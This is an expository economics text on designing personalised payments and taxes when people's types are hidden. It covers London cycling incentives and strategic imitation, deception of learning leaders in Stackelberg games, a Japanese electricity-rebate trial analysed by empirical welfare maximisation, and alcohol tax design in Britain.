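When the profiles are hard to tell apart, K is small and this period is longer. Araldo and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about people can protect a regulator. In the example above, however, K is about 1.67 and the right-hand side is about 1.5, so the guarantee covers only the first trip, when the regulator has no record to use.

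### Eighteen trips in London

Araldo and colleagues fitted the model to travel diaries that Londoners kept between 2012 and 2015, using about 34,000 trips by bicycle, public transport or car. They looked for three profiles, and each turned out to favour one mode. The fitting procedure made this more likely, because it began by grouping people by the modes they used and required the first profile to prefer cycling.

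For the second and third profiles, the paper's main text gives a − b where it should give b, as the supplement shows. The printed values imply that these two profiles like cycling much more than the first, although the paper orders profiles from most to least willing to cycle. The correct values fit that ordering.

| Profile | Share of travellers | a − b | Payment | Chance of cycling without it | Chance with it |
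|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 21% | £0.36 | £0 | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Public transport user | 39% | −£11.73 | £0.15 | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Driver | 39% | −£11.93 | £0.91 | 3.8% | 4.8% |

The simulation follows a cyclist for 18 trips and is repeated 100 times. The cyclist either behaves honestly or imitates one of the other profiles throughout. For comparison, a second regulator believes whatever profile the cyclist declares and lets them travel as they like afterwards. With this second regulator, the cyclist earns 55p a trip more by posing as a driver than by being honest, and 8p more by posing as a public transport user. With the regulator that learns from choices, the cyclist loses about 16p a trip by posing as either. Over the 18 trips, posing as a driver to this regulator gains the cyclist £0.49 but costs them £3.36.

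A cyclist who pretends to be a driver has to cycle as rarely as a real driver would, which is on only one trip in 21 when offered £0.91. The cyclist therefore gives up nearly all of their cycling and hardly ever collects the money.

The formula guarantees deterrence for about 25 trips if the cyclist imitates a driver, and about 23 if they imitate a public transport user. Deterrence actually lasts indefinitely, because the gain from imitation can't exceed R, about 5p a trip here, however convinced the regulator becomes, while the cost is at least 17p. Araldo and colleagues calculate that posing as a driver loses 13p a trip in the long run.

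That long-run figure also casts doubt on their explanation. By then the regulator is fully convinced, so its slowness no longer protects it, yet the cyclist still loses almost as much by lying as over the first 18 trips. The cyclist is deterred mainly by having to travel like a driver. Unlike the learning regulator, the credulous one believes people at once and never holds them to what they declared. In London, the second difference matters much more.

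With other numbers, a patient traveller gains by lying. *Personalized Demand Management for Sustainable Behavior* (Mayer, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier version of the model, in which travellers choose between a train and a car. It shows that learning from choices reduces the set of cases in which deception benefits the traveller, but does not show that it eliminates them. In its numerical example, an honest train lover gets an expected benefit of about 4 per trip compared with always driving. Once the regulator mistakes the same person for the most reluctant profile, it offers an incentive of 7. The liar then takes the train half the time and gets a benefit of 6.

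London travellers also have little to gain by lying because the scheme is small. If every traveller received the right payment, cycling would rise from about 14.2% of trips to 14.6%. Most of the money goes to drivers for trips they would have cycled anyway, so each additional bicycle trip by a driver costs about £4.30 and avoids £2.67 of harm. The regulator accepts this because it counts each pound of spending as only 56p, a weight Araldo and colleagues chose to make the driver's payment match one from a Norwegian cycling experiment. If the regulator counted each pound in full, the formula would pay nothing to anyone, and travellers would have no reason to lie.

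### Deceiving a learning leader

Earlier research on Stackelberg games was more pessimistic about leaders who learn from their followers. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranger who can patrol one of two conservation areas while a poacher attacks one of them. Type A poachers find the first area especially profitable, so the ranger does best against them by patrolling it three quarters of the time, which leaves them with an expected payoff of zero. Type B poachers value both areas equally, so the ranger splits the time evenly. If a type A poacher behaves like a type B, the ranger also splits the time evenly, and the poacher's expected payoff rises to 1.

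*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, by Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), shows that in a broad class of such security games, the attacker's best lie leads the defender to the plan that is safest against the worst possible attacker. She could have worked out that plan without learning anything. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, extend the analysis to all Stackelberg games with finitely many options. They prove that a follower can always compute a nearly optimal set of false preferences in a reasonable time. In one of their examples, lying raises the follower's payoff from α to 1, where α can be as close to zero as one likes.

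Araldo and colleagues consider these results too pessimistic because the follower in them only has to report a false profile. This criticism is only partly fair, since both of the 2019 papers require the follower to keep acting as the false type would. They do leave out what the follower loses by lying while the leader is still learning, a period they treat as brief compared with what follows. The bigger difference is that a poacher can imitate another type of poacher and still attack the area he wanted, while a cyclist would have to give up cycling to pass for a driver.

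The ranger can exploit the same requirement. If she patrols the first area just over half the time against anyone who appears to be a B, a real B attacks the second area. Anyone posing as a B has to do the same, which is a losing choice for type A. Type A then no longer gains by lying, and the ranger's payoff against real Bs falls by only 0.005. The regulator in the London model sets each payment as if everyone were honest, but a transport regulator could similarly design the payments for each profile to account for likely impostors.

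### Travellers who plan ahead

The London traveller picks one profile and imitates it on every trip. This restriction excludes some simple plans that are profitable, although Araldo and colleagues defend it by saying that real people don't carry out elaborate long-term plans. For example, with no record of past trips, the regulator assumes the profile with the lowest payment and offers £0. If a cyclist skips that first ride, the record fits a driver best, and the next offer is £0.91. Cycling on the second trip then gives them £0.36 of enjoyment and £0.91 in cash, a total of £1.27, compared with £0.72 for cycling both times.

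The trick works only once. After the second trip, the regulator is convinced that the traveller is a cyclist, and the offer returns to zero. If the traveller then stops cycling for a few trips, the offer rises only to £0.15, because the record fits a public transport user better than a driver. So even a traveller who plans ahead makes little money from the trick. An honest cyclist also has a 48% chance of not cycling on the first trip, so the regulator will often make the £0.91 offer to people who aren't trying to deceive it.

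How much planning pays depends on patience. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study followers who value each round's payoff at a fraction γ of the previous round's. If the leader waits d rounds before using what it has seen, a follower will never give up more than

γ^d / (1 − γ)

in the current round to mislead it, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, the most a follower would sacrifice is about 0.05. Here slowness really does protect the leader, because the reward for lying comes too late to be attractive. It works less well on commuters who expect to make the same trip for years. With γ = 0.99, the same protection takes a delay of more than 750 trips, and the regulator pays for that delay by using outdated information.

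Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, instead limit how much a follower can manipulate. Their follower knows the leader's learning rule and can plan ahead, but the total squared distance between their actions and their best immediate responses must stay within a budget M. Over T rounds, the leader's worst-case loss from not knowing the follower's type grows in proportion to the larger of

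log T and min(M, T).

With a fixed budget, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the average loss stays above zero under every learning rule in the class studied. The proof relies on the fact that if the leader can tell two types apart accurately, one of them gains by imitating the other. This supports Araldo and colleagues' claim that the better a regulator is at telling people apart, the more reason they have to pretend.

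Manipulation can even help a leader whose learning rule is poor. In an example from Güçlü and colleagues, the leader's estimate averages only 46% of the true value when the follower is honest. The follower wants the estimate to be three times the true value, and with a small budget raises it to 48%, which is closer to the truth. With a larger budget, the manipulation does more harm than good.

### Changing behaviour without lying

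People can also respond to personalised payments by changing their circumstances. Araldo and colleagues cite evidence that some people worked less to qualify for a subsidy meant for the under-employed. A household that buys a car may become less willing to cycle, and the London regulator would then be right to classify it as a driver and offer it £0.91. The cost of manipulation does not deter such changes, because nobody is acting against their true preferences.

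In *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, Jaag (2026) models a related effect among producers that doesn't require them to deceive anyone. Two groups specialise in opposite directions, which exposes other households to income risks they can't insure. The government later gets a noisy signal of which group went which way, and directs a public service accordingly. The service is worth more to producers who have specialised in the direction it supports. If producers expect the signal to be more precise, they specialise further, so better information increases the harm unless the government also raises its charge on specialisation.

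Jaag also considers a government that asks for reports and checks some of them at random. Let G be the gain from a lie that nobody detects, F the fine for a detected one, and m the margin by which honesty should beat lying. The government then needs to check a share

(G + m) / (G + F)

of reports. If a lie is worth £10, the fine is £90 and the margin is £5, it has to check 15% of them. It must also commit to the checks in advance, since they look like a waste of money once everyone is telling the truth. For a transport regulator, this would work with facts such as whether a household owns a car. No inspector can check how much someone dislikes cycling.

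## Energy rebates in Japan assigned from trial data

The London regulator needs a record of each traveller's past choices. A regulator without such records can run a randomised trial, in which a lottery decides who gets a payment, and compare how different kinds of household respond. It can then decide which kinds of household should get a standard offer, but it cannot set individual payments like those in the Rhône. In *Choosing Who Chooses*, Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2022) worked out such a rule for electricity rebates, using a trial they ran with Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

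### A week in August

Japanese households pay about 25 yen for a kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity at any time of day. The wholesale price has sometimes exceeded 100 yen on hot afternoons, but the flat price gives households no financial reason to use less then. From 24 to 30 August 2020, trial participants received 100 yen, about a dollar, for each kWh they cut between 1 and 5 p.m., relative to their own July average for those hours. Households that used more than in July paid no penalty.

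The researchers paid households around Osaka and Nagoya 2,000 yen to take part, and 3,870 had complete data. A lottery assigned 1,577 of them to receive no rebate, enrolled 1,486 in the rebate automatically, and let the other 807 sign up by postcard or email. Only 300 of the 807, or 37%, did so, although nobody could lose money by enrolling. One likely reason is inertia, since a household that cut its peak use by a tenth would earn only about a dollar.

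*Paternalism, Autonomy, or Both?* (Ida, Ishihara and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis of the same trial, estimates that automatic enrolment cut peak use by about 9% and that free choice cut it by about 5%, averaged over everyone who had the choice. In the half of households whose use rose least between late morning and afternoon, enrolment cut peak use by 10% and choice by only 2%. In the other half, the cuts were 8% and 7%.

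### What a saved kilowatt-hour is worth

The regulator in this case counts the savings to the electricity system and the cost of running the programme. The welfare gain from enrolling a household is

(½ × (c − p) + δ) × kWh saved − a.

Here p is the price of 25 yen per kWh and c is the cost of producing another kWh at peak times, which Ida and colleagues set at 125 yen. A household first gives up the uses it values least. The first kWh it saves was worth 25 yen to it and the last 125, for an average of 75. Each would have cost 125 yen to produce, so society gains an average of 50 yen per kWh saved. The rebate isn't counted in this gain because it only moves money between people.

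The term δ is the value of needing fewer power stations. It is based on a reference price of 9,425 yen per kilowatt in Japan's capacity market, or 337 yen per kWh over the 28 peak hours of the week. In total, a saved kWh is worth about 387 yen. Running the programme costs a = 291 yen per household, so a household must save about 0.75 kWh to cover that cost. This is 7% of what the average household used at peak hours in a July week.

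Most of this value depends on the assumption that savings in one week of August let Japan build less capacity. If they do not, a saved kWh is worth only 50 yen, and a household would have to cut more than half of its peak use to cover the cost. The best policy would then probably be no programme.

### When to let people choose

Automatic enrolment costs 291 yen per household, even for households that hardly respond. Letting households choose can avoid this waste if the right ones sign up. Suppose enrolling one half of a group yields a net gain of 3 per household, and enrolling the other half yields a net loss of 1 per household.

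| Who gets the rebate | Average net gain |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Everybody | 1 |
| Those who choose it, if these are the gainers | 1.5 |
| Those who choose it, if these are the losers | −0.5 |

The last row can happen because the rebate pays for any fall in use, whatever the reason. A family that will be on holiday in late August has an incentive to sign up, even though it would have saved the same amount without the rebate. A busy household that would respond well if enrolled may never send the postcard. Even if only gainers sign up, choice beats automatic enrolment only when more than two thirds of gainers sign up.

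Letting households choose a rebate is better than enrolling them all automatically if those who would decline would bring a net loss. It is better than offering no rebate if those who would accept bring a net gain. A trial with three groups (no rebate, automatic enrolment and free choice) can measure both. Across the whole sample, the net gain was 181 yen per household with free choice and 121 yen with automatic enrolment. Since 37% signed up when given the choice, each of them brought a gain of about 181/0.37, or 486 yen. Enrolling the other 63% as well would reduce the gain by 60 yen per household in the sample, which is a loss of about 60/0.63, or 95 yen, for each household that declined. This assumes that people respond in the same way to a rebate they chose as to one they received automatically.

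On average, then, people sorted themselves roughly as the regulator would want. But the advantage of choice over enrolment is 60 yen with a standard error of 110, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Finding the best rule

A regulator can use what it knows about households to decide which to enrol, which to exclude and which to let choose. Ida and colleagues use empirical welfare maximisation to find the best rule for deciding this. Kitagawa, a member of the team, published the method with Tetenov in 2018.

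The method first estimates how well any given rule would have done. It looks only at households for which the lottery happened to pick the same option as the rule would, and calculates

(1/n) × sum of Y(i)/P(i) over the matching households,

where n is the size of the whole sample, Y(i) is a household's contribution to welfare and P(i) is the probability that the lottery gave it that option. Take a rule that enrols low-income households and lets the others choose. The lottery enrolled two households in five, so a low-income household that it enrolled counts two and a half times. It gave one in five a choice, so a richer household with a choice counts five times. A low-income household without a rebate counts for nothing. The weights make up for the households left out, and the estimate requires no theory of why people save electricity.

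The method then picks the rule with the highest estimate from a limited class. Without a limit, it would pick a rule so detailed that it fitted chance patterns in this sample. Ida and colleagues allow decision trees, which sort households by yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above a certain level. Each household is sorted by up to six questions, which gives up to 64 groups. The questions can cover five characteristics: afternoon use compared with late morning, afternoon use compared with early evening, income, the number of people at home on weekdays, and the household's confidence that it can save energy. Checking every tree of this size would take too long, so the researchers find the best three questions for the whole sample and then the best three for each of the eight resulting groups.

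| Policy | Households that get the rebate | Net gain per household (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol everybody | 100% | 121 yen (99) |
| Let everybody choose | 37% | 181 yen (112) |
| Best rule without choice | 52% | 186 yen (67) |
| Best rule with choice | 49% | 477 yen (87) |

If the rule cannot let households choose whether to enroll, the best one gains 66 yen over enrolling everybody, well within the sampling error. When the rule can give households that choice, the gain rises to 356 yen, which is unlikely to be due to chance. About the same number of households get the rebate under both rules, so the improvement comes from reaching different households.

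The estimates for each group explain why.

| What the best rule does | Share of households | Net gain from those who would sign up | Net gain from those who would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets them choose | 45% | 2,203 yen | −742 yen |
| Enrols them | 31% | −187 yen | 600 yen |
| Excludes them | 24% | −738 yen | −69 yen |

In the first group, the households that want the rebate are the ones that should get it. In the second, reluctant households seem to save more than willing ones, so the regulator does better not to ask households whether they want the rebate. However, the estimate for willing households is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1,293 to 919 yen.

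### How much of the gain is luck

A regulator that compares thousands of rules on one sample will tend to pick one that was lucky in that sample, and so overestimate its benefit. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In 500 simulated trials, Ida and colleagues found that the uncorrected estimate for the winning rule exaggerated its advantage over enrolling everybody by 573 yen, which is more than the 356-yen advantage they report for the real trial.

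They therefore judge the rule on artificial data. They use a statistical model to predict each household's electricity use from the behaviour of other households, then add randomly reshuffled prediction errors. In the simulations, the correction reduced the average error to 8 yen, but they have no mathematical proof that it works in general. The simulated trials also came from models fitted to the original data.

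The estimate also changed between versions of the paper. In September 2023, Ida and colleagues reported that adding choice raised the gain by 42%, but in the December 2024 revision it more than doubles the gain. The trial and the share of households given each option are the same in both versions, so the difference presumably comes from how they estimated the gain.

Another reason for caution about the 477 yen is that roughly 80% of it comes from the 17% of households that would have a choice under the rule and sign up. The trial's free-choice group contained only about 140 such households. At 387 yen per kWh, their net gain of 2,203 yen implies that they saved an average of about 6.5 kWh in the week, when the average household used 10.7 kWh at peak hours in a July week. Some families can save that much by going out for the afternoon, but it is a surprisingly large average for a reward of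 a few dollars. The evidence that choice helps some households is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps them.

### How large the payment should be

Every participant in Japan got the same rate of 100 yen. Chen and Xie (2022), in *Personalized Subsidy Rules*, let the regulator vary the amount with people's characteristics, and study how the size of a subsidy determines who takes it up. People who look alike to the regulator still differ in their resistance, meaning how much it takes to persuade them. A small subsidy attracts only the least resistant, and a larger one attracts others too.

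Suppose four similar households would join a programme for subsidies of 50, 100, 200 and 400 yen respectively. The net gains to society from each household joining are 3, 2, 1 and −2, either in that order or in reverse. The subsidy is again only a transfer.

| Subsidy | Households that join | Total gain if the keenest bring most | Total gain if the keenest bring least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 yen | 1 | 3 | −2 |
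| 100 yen | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| 200 yen | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 400 yen | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The marginal treatment effect is the average gain from people at a given level of resistance. Chen and Xie call it positive selection when the people keenest to join bring the largest gains. The regulator should then raise the subsidy until the next household to join would bring no gain. In the example, a subsidy of 200 yen gives a total of 6, which is the first-best, while requiring all four households to join gives only 4. Chen and Xie prove that under positive selection the best subsidy always achieves as much as a regulator could by observing people's resistance directly. If the keenest households bring the smallest gains, no single payment can attract only the right three, and the regulator's best option is to pay enough for all four.

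Chen and Xie apply this to an experiment with wage subsidies for female college students in Jordan. The original researchers concluded that the subsidies did not raise long-term employment. Chen and Xie calculate that the subsidy was far above the optimum, so it may have drawn in many women who gained little from it. They also find that medical students benefit more than others and should be offered a different amount.

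Positive selection is plausible when people choose a course of study for its effect on their own earnings, but less certain when the benefit goes to others. In Japan, it seems to hold for the households that should have a choice and to be reversed for those the rule enrols.

The model also assumes that a larger subsidy changes who takes part but not what participants achieve. This is roughly right for electricity. Zhou, Balandat and Tomlin (2017), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Residential Demand Response*, studied about 7,000 households in California that received random rewards for cutting their use for up to an hour. They estimated that raising the reward from 5 cents to $3 per kWh would increase the saving only from about 0.10 to 0.14 kWh each time.

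### From summer to winter

A rule fitted to one week in August may fail in another season. *Dynamic Targeting* (Ida, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024) analyses 2,400 households that took part in two lotteries in 2020, one for the August rebate and one for a December rebate on evening use. The rebates cut peak use by 5.0% in August and 3.2% in December.

The August figure of 5% covers the same week and regions as the 9% in the team's 2021 analysis. At 5%, the average household would fall short of the 7% needed to cover a cost of 291 yen, though the 2024 paper assigns only half that cost to each season. The registration of a later trial, *A field experiment on energy conservation with manipulation*, also gives 5% as the average effect of a 100-yen rebate. That trial doubles the rebate to 200 yen to get a larger response.

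Ida and colleagues looked for the best plan for both seasons using only what they knew before August. The plan they found gave 31% of households a rebate in summer only, 42% in winter only and 24% in both. Most households worth paying in one season were therefore not worth paying in the other. But the plan gained 845 yen per household, only 75 yen more than the best plan that treated each household the same way in both seasons, and the standard errors are around 300 yen.

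Waiting to see how households behaved in August before deciding about December raised the estimated gain to 1,684 yen. Ida and colleagues give three reasons why this flexibility helps:

- Some households learn how to save, so a second rebate works better (186 yen).
- Some form habits and go on saving without a second rebate (287 yen).
- A household's response in August helps to predict its response in December (361 yen).

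The rest comes from the direct effects of the rebates in each season. Averaged over all households, neither learning nor habits had a statistically detectable effect, so these gains depend on picking the right households. The total again looks high, because the December part implies that the average household would cut its peak use by about a fifth, although the rebate alone cut it by less than 5%.

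Using August behaviour to decide about December also gives households a reason to behave differently in August, like the London cyclist who skips a ride to get a better offer. Households in the trial had no such reason, because both decisions were made by lottery. The 2024 paper assumes that households would not change their August behaviour for this reason under a real rule. In a newer version, Ida and colleagues examine how such anticipation affects the gain.

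The July baseline has the same weakness. The researchers didn't tell participants how they would calculate it until the last day of July, when it was too late to run the air conditioning harder for a bigger rebate. A permanent programme could not keep its method secret. Japan's government launched a similar national rebate in 2022. Economists tend to favour prices that rise at peak times, but the government prefers rebates because they leave no customer with a higher bill.

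A national programme would also reach people unlike those in the trial. Compared with a random sample of 2,070 other customers in the area, the volunteers used slightly more electricity, had higher incomes and were more confident that they could save energy.

### Which characteristics a rule may use

The best rule with choice happens to favour poorer households. Those it excludes have an average income of 7.9 million yen, compared with 6.0 million for those it enrols and 5.7 million for those it lets choose. The excluded households also have more people at home. According to an abstract of an earlier version of *Choosing Who Chooses*, combining enrolment, exclusion and choice also does best when the welfare measure gives weight to equality. Still, the rule denies a quarter of households an offer that could only have benefited them, because similar households saved too little energy.

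Some of the characteristics would be hard to use in practice. Households rate their own confidence on a five-point scale, so once they know that a higher score makes a rebate more likely, they can report a higher score more easily than they could fake a meter reading.

Using other characteristics may be unlawful or seem unfair. Many countries restrict the use of sex, ethnicity or disability in deciding who receives a public benefit. The five characteristics include none of these, but income and the number of people at home may be correlated with them, so a rule can disadvantage a protected group without mentioning it.

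Empirical welfare maximisation can at least estimate the welfare lost to such limits. The regulator bars the rule from using a characteristic, searches for the best rule again and compares the two gains. If dropping income reduced the gain by only 20 yen per household, few people would defend keeping it. However, a trial of this size could not measure such a small difference, because the standard errors of the differences between policies are about 80 to 130 yen.

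## Alcohol taxes when drinkers do unequal harm

In the Japanese trial, a saved kilowatt-hour was worth the same whichever household saved it, but the harm from a glass of wine depends on who drinks it. Someone who has it with dinner may harm no one, while someone who has already drunk half a bottle of vodka may end up under arrest. The regulator can see and tax what shops sell, but it cannot see which kind of drinker is buying. Social welfare is what drinkers gain from alcohol, plus tax revenue, minus the harm drinking does to other people, mainly through crime and the cost of public health care.

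### Why everybody gets the same schedule

Economists first worked out the consequences of hidden types for income tax. Mirrlees's *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (1971) studied a government that would like to take more from people with a high earning ability but sees only what they earn. Suppose two people work 40 hours a week, one at £40 an hour and the other at £20. The second earns £800 and receives a top-up of £100. If the government taxes the first worker's £1,600 too heavily, that worker can cut back to 20 hours, earn £800 and collect the top-up too. To prevent this, the government has to leave the abler worker at least as well off as they would be working 20 hours with the top-up, which limits how much it can redistribute. *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* argues that the difficulty arises entirely because people can choose how much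 they work. If they couldn't, the government could achieve the same outcome as if it could see their ability.

The same limit applies to any good. Let a person of type θ buy the quantity q(θ), which is worth u(q(θ), θ) to them, and pay t(θ) in total. A scheme is incentive-compatible if nobody gains by acting like another type θ′:

u(q(θ), θ) − t(θ) ≥ u(q(θ′), θ) − t(θ′).

Two people who buy the same amount must therefore pay the same, because otherwise the one who pays more would imitate the other. If we write the condition for each member of any pair and add the two inequalities, we also find that the person with the stronger taste for the good must end up with at least as much of it, so no scheme can get the keenest drinkers to drink less than moderate ones.

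Asking people how much harm they do doesn't help either. Kang (2026) points out in *Prices vs. Quantities* that the answer would affect only what a person pays and gets, not how much they enjoy the good. So two drinkers with the same tastes will give whichever answer brings the better deal, even if one drives home afterwards and the other walks.

According to a 1979 theorem, which Hammond summarises in *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers*, the incentive-compatible schemes in a very large economy are exactly those that let each person choose from a set of options that does not depend on their own characteristics. If everyone picks their favourite from the same list, nobody can gain by posing as somebody else. Conversely, any incentive-compatible scheme can be turned into such a list by collecting every combination of quantity and payment that it gives to anyone. When the whole population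 is offered this list, each person will pick the combination the scheme assigned to them. Renes and Zoutman (2014), in *When a Price is Enough*, call this result the "principle of taxation", since the list amounts to a tax schedule.

The size of the population matters because the regulator may need to know the mix of types to draw up the list. Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, explain that one person's lie doesn't change the apparent mix in an infinitely large economy, so nobody can change the list in their own favor by lying. One false report could shift the tax rate in a village of twenty, but the infinite economy is a good approximation of a market with millions of drinkers.

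### The best single tax

If every drink did the same harm, a Pigouvian tax would solve the problem. When harm varies between drinkers, a regulator limited to one rate has to compromise. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, found the best single rate.

Let each unit that person i buys cost others h(i), and let s(i) be the number of units person i gives up when the tax rises by £1. At a tax of τ, the last unit each person buys is worth τ more to them than it costs to produce. If the tax rises a little, person i loses τ on every unit given up and other people gain h(i). Welfare therefore changes at the rate

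sum of s(i) × (h(i) − τ),

and the best tax makes this zero:

τ = sum of s(i) × h(i) ÷ sum of s(i).

This is an average of the harms, weighted by how much each person's drinking responds to the price. Someone who would never change their drinking has no weight, however much harm they do, because the tax cannot prevent any of it.

If a light drinker does £0.10 of harm per unit and gives up 2 units for each £1 of tax per unit, and a heavy drinker does £1 of harm per unit and gives up 1, the best single tax is (2 × 0.1 + 1 × 1)/3, or £0.40 per unit. If demand falls linearly with price, the welfare lost on each person is ½ × s × (h − τ)², where s is the number of units they give up per £1 of tax, h is the harm they do per unit, and τ is the tax per unit.

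| | Light drinker | Heavy drinker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without a tax | £0.01 | £0.50 | £0.51 |
| Loss with a tax of £0.40 | £0.09 | £0.18 | £0.27 |

The tax removes £0.24 of the £0.51, or about 47%. A tax equal to the simple average harm of £0.55 would remove only 40%, because it doesn't account for the light drinker responding twice as strongly as the heavy drinker. Even the best rate is less than half what the heavy drinker should pay and four times what the light drinker should pay, so the light drinker now drinks too little.

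### Tastes that give drinkers away

The regulator can do better if the two people like different drinks. Suppose beer accounts for nine tenths of the light drinker's response to tax and a fifth of the heavy drinker's, with spirits making up the rest. Suppose also that neither person switches between the two. Diamond's rule, applied to each drink separately, then gives a tax of £0.19 on beer and £0.82 on spirits. Together these taxes remove 73% of the loss. Both people still face the same price list, but the heavy drinker now pays more per unit because of what they buy.

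In reality people do switch, so a tax on one drink also changes how much alcohol they get from the others. The condition for the best tax on drink l then covers every drink k:

sum over people and drinks of (tax on k − harm by i) × (change in i's alcohol from k when the tax on l rises) = 0.

A tax on weak cider may do damage if it drives heavy drinkers to vodka.

The regulator can learn even more from how much a person buys than from which product they choose. If the light drinker has five drinks a week and the heavy drinker more than twenty, the regulator could charge £0.10 on each of the first ten drinks each week and £1 on each one after that. Each person's last drink would then carry a tax equal to the harm it does, which is the first-best, and everyone would still face the same schedule. But this only works if someone tracks each person's purchases, and shops tax a bottle without knowing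 how many others the buyer has bought that week.

### What British households drink

Griffith, O'Connell and Smith (2018), in *Tax design in the alcohol market*, calculated such taxes for Britain. Their data come from households that scanned the groceries they brought home. Of these households, 11,634 bought alcohol in both 2010 and 2011. The data leave out pubs and restaurants, but shops account for 77% of the alcohol people buy.

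The researchers used purchases in 2010 to sort households into five groups, each of which bought a fifth of all the alcohol. They then used purchases in 2011 to estimate how each group responded to prices. In their model, a household that goes shopping picks one of 69 combinations of product and size, or no alcohol at all. Shops may raise prices when demand is high, which would make people look less sensitive to price than they are. To limit this, the researchers relied on price changes caused by things that affect costs, such as alcohol duties and exchange rates.

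| Share of households | Standard drinks per adult per week | Change in alcohol bought if all its prices rise by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 1.7 | −2.26% |
| 17% | 6.1 | −1.28% |
| 10% | 10.9 | −1.10% |
| 6% | 17.9 | −1.21% |
| 3% | 35.1 | −0.96% |

The heaviest drinkers respond least in percentage terms, but Diamond's rule depends on the number of drinks each group cuts. A 0.96% cut from 35.1 drinks a week is about a third of a drink, while a 2.26% cut from 1.7 drinks is about a twenty-fifth of a drink. A tax therefore prevents far more drinking per person in the group that probably does the most harm, so the best rate is higher than the average harm.

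Heavy drinkers also buy stronger drinks that cost less per unit of alcohol. When the price of strong spirits rises, 59% of the purchases that the lightest group gives up are not replaced by other alcohol. In the heaviest group the figure is 11%, and wine replaces half of the lost purchases.

### The rates and what they gain

The scanners recorded nothing about fights, accidents or hospital visits. Griffith and colleagues therefore assumed that harm depends only on how much alcohol a household buys per adult, Z, and takes the form

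φ₀Z + φ₁Z².

They chose the two constants so that total harm came to £7.25 billion a year, a figure that goes back to a Cabinet Office study. They then varied the share of harm that comes from heavy drinkers (the top three groups in the table). These households buy more than the British guidelines recommend, and they make up 19% of the sample but buy 60% of the alcohol.

If heavy drinkers do 60% of the harm, the same as their share of alcohol consumption, every unit of alcohol is equally harmful and the best tax is 27p per 10 ml of pure alcohol, whatever the drink. If they do 95% of the harm, the best single rate is 37p. The researchers also considered setting eight separate rates, for strong and weak versions of beer, wine, spirits and cider. Once heavy drinkers do more than 80% of the harm, the best rate on spirits above 20% alcohol exceeds 40p, or over £11 on a standard bottle of vodka.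 Ordinary wine has the next highest rate, followed by beer and strong cider. Fortified wine, weak cider and weak spirits have the lowest rates.

Spirits are the first candidate for a higher tax because heavy drinkers get over four times as much alcohol from them as light drinkers do, and because most of the alternatives are weaker. A higher price for strong spirits cuts heavy drinkers' total alcohol consumption by more than twice as much as light drinkers'. Raising the price of weak cider or fortified wine makes heavy drinkers consume slightly more alcohol, because they switch to stronger drinks.

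The next table compares both systems with Britain's 2011 duties, assuming heavy drinkers do 80% of the harm.

| Change in £ billion a year | Single rate | Eight rates |
|---|---|---|
| Drinkers' benefit from alcohol, after paying for it | −1.55 | −1.20 |
| Tax revenue | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| Harm to others | −2.70 | −2.88 |
| Social welfare | +1.11 | +1.24 |

Most of the gain comes from taxing all alcohol at one well-chosen rate, which gains £1.11 billion. Varying the rate by drink adds only £0.13 billion. The 2011 duties taxed wine and cider by the litre, so a strong cider could be taxed less per unit of alcohol than a weak one. Under the eight rates, the average heavy-drinking household loses £119 a year and the average light-drinking household loses £21, before counting the reduction in harm.

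The extra £0.13 billion depends heavily on assumptions. It falls to zero if all alcohol is equally harmful, and rises to over £0.35 billion if heavy drinkers do 95% of the harm. The calculation also assumes that a pound of tax revenue is worth £1. The eight rates raise £0.41 billion less than the single rate, so if a pound of revenue were worth £1.20, the gain from using them would fall to about £0.05 billion unless the government adjusted the rates. The case for taxing alcohol by its strength is much more secure than the case for a special rate on spirits.

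Griffith and colleagues also calculate the first-best, in which each household pays a tax rate equal to the harm done by its last drink. This would add another £1.23 billion to the gain from the eight rates. They describe it as a separate rate for each household, which no government could run. But in their model harm depends only on how much a household drinks in total, so a single schedule that rose with this total would achieve the same result. The £1.23 billion is therefore the value of knowing each household's total consumption, and the regulator would need no other information about the household. If people who drink the same amount do different harm, as seems likely, knowing total consumption would not be enough to achieve the first-best.

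### Prices or quantities

A government can also regulate the quantity directly. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a fixed quantity does better than a fixed price. In his model, a regulator must choose its policy before it knows what it will cost an industry to cut pollution. Under a fixed price, firms cut until the next ton costs as much as the price, so they cut less when cutting turns out to be expensive, while under a fixed quantity they cut the same amount whatever the cost.

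Let the cost of cutting one more ton rise by C with each ton cut, and let the benefit of one more ton fall by B. If σ² is the variance of the error in the regulator's estimate of this cost, the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

σ² × (C − B) / (2C²).

For example, suppose C is £2, B is £1, and each ton turns out to cost £6 more than expected. The best response is to cut 2 tons fewer than planned, because each ton fewer narrows the £6 gap between cost and benefit by £3. Firms facing a fixed price cut 3 tons fewer, and firms with a fixed quantity don't adjust. The welfare loss is half of £3 times the square of the error in tons. The error is 1 ton under the fixed price, which loses £1.50, and 2 tons under the fixed quantity, which loses £6. The difference of £4.50 matches the formula for a cost error of £6 in either direction.

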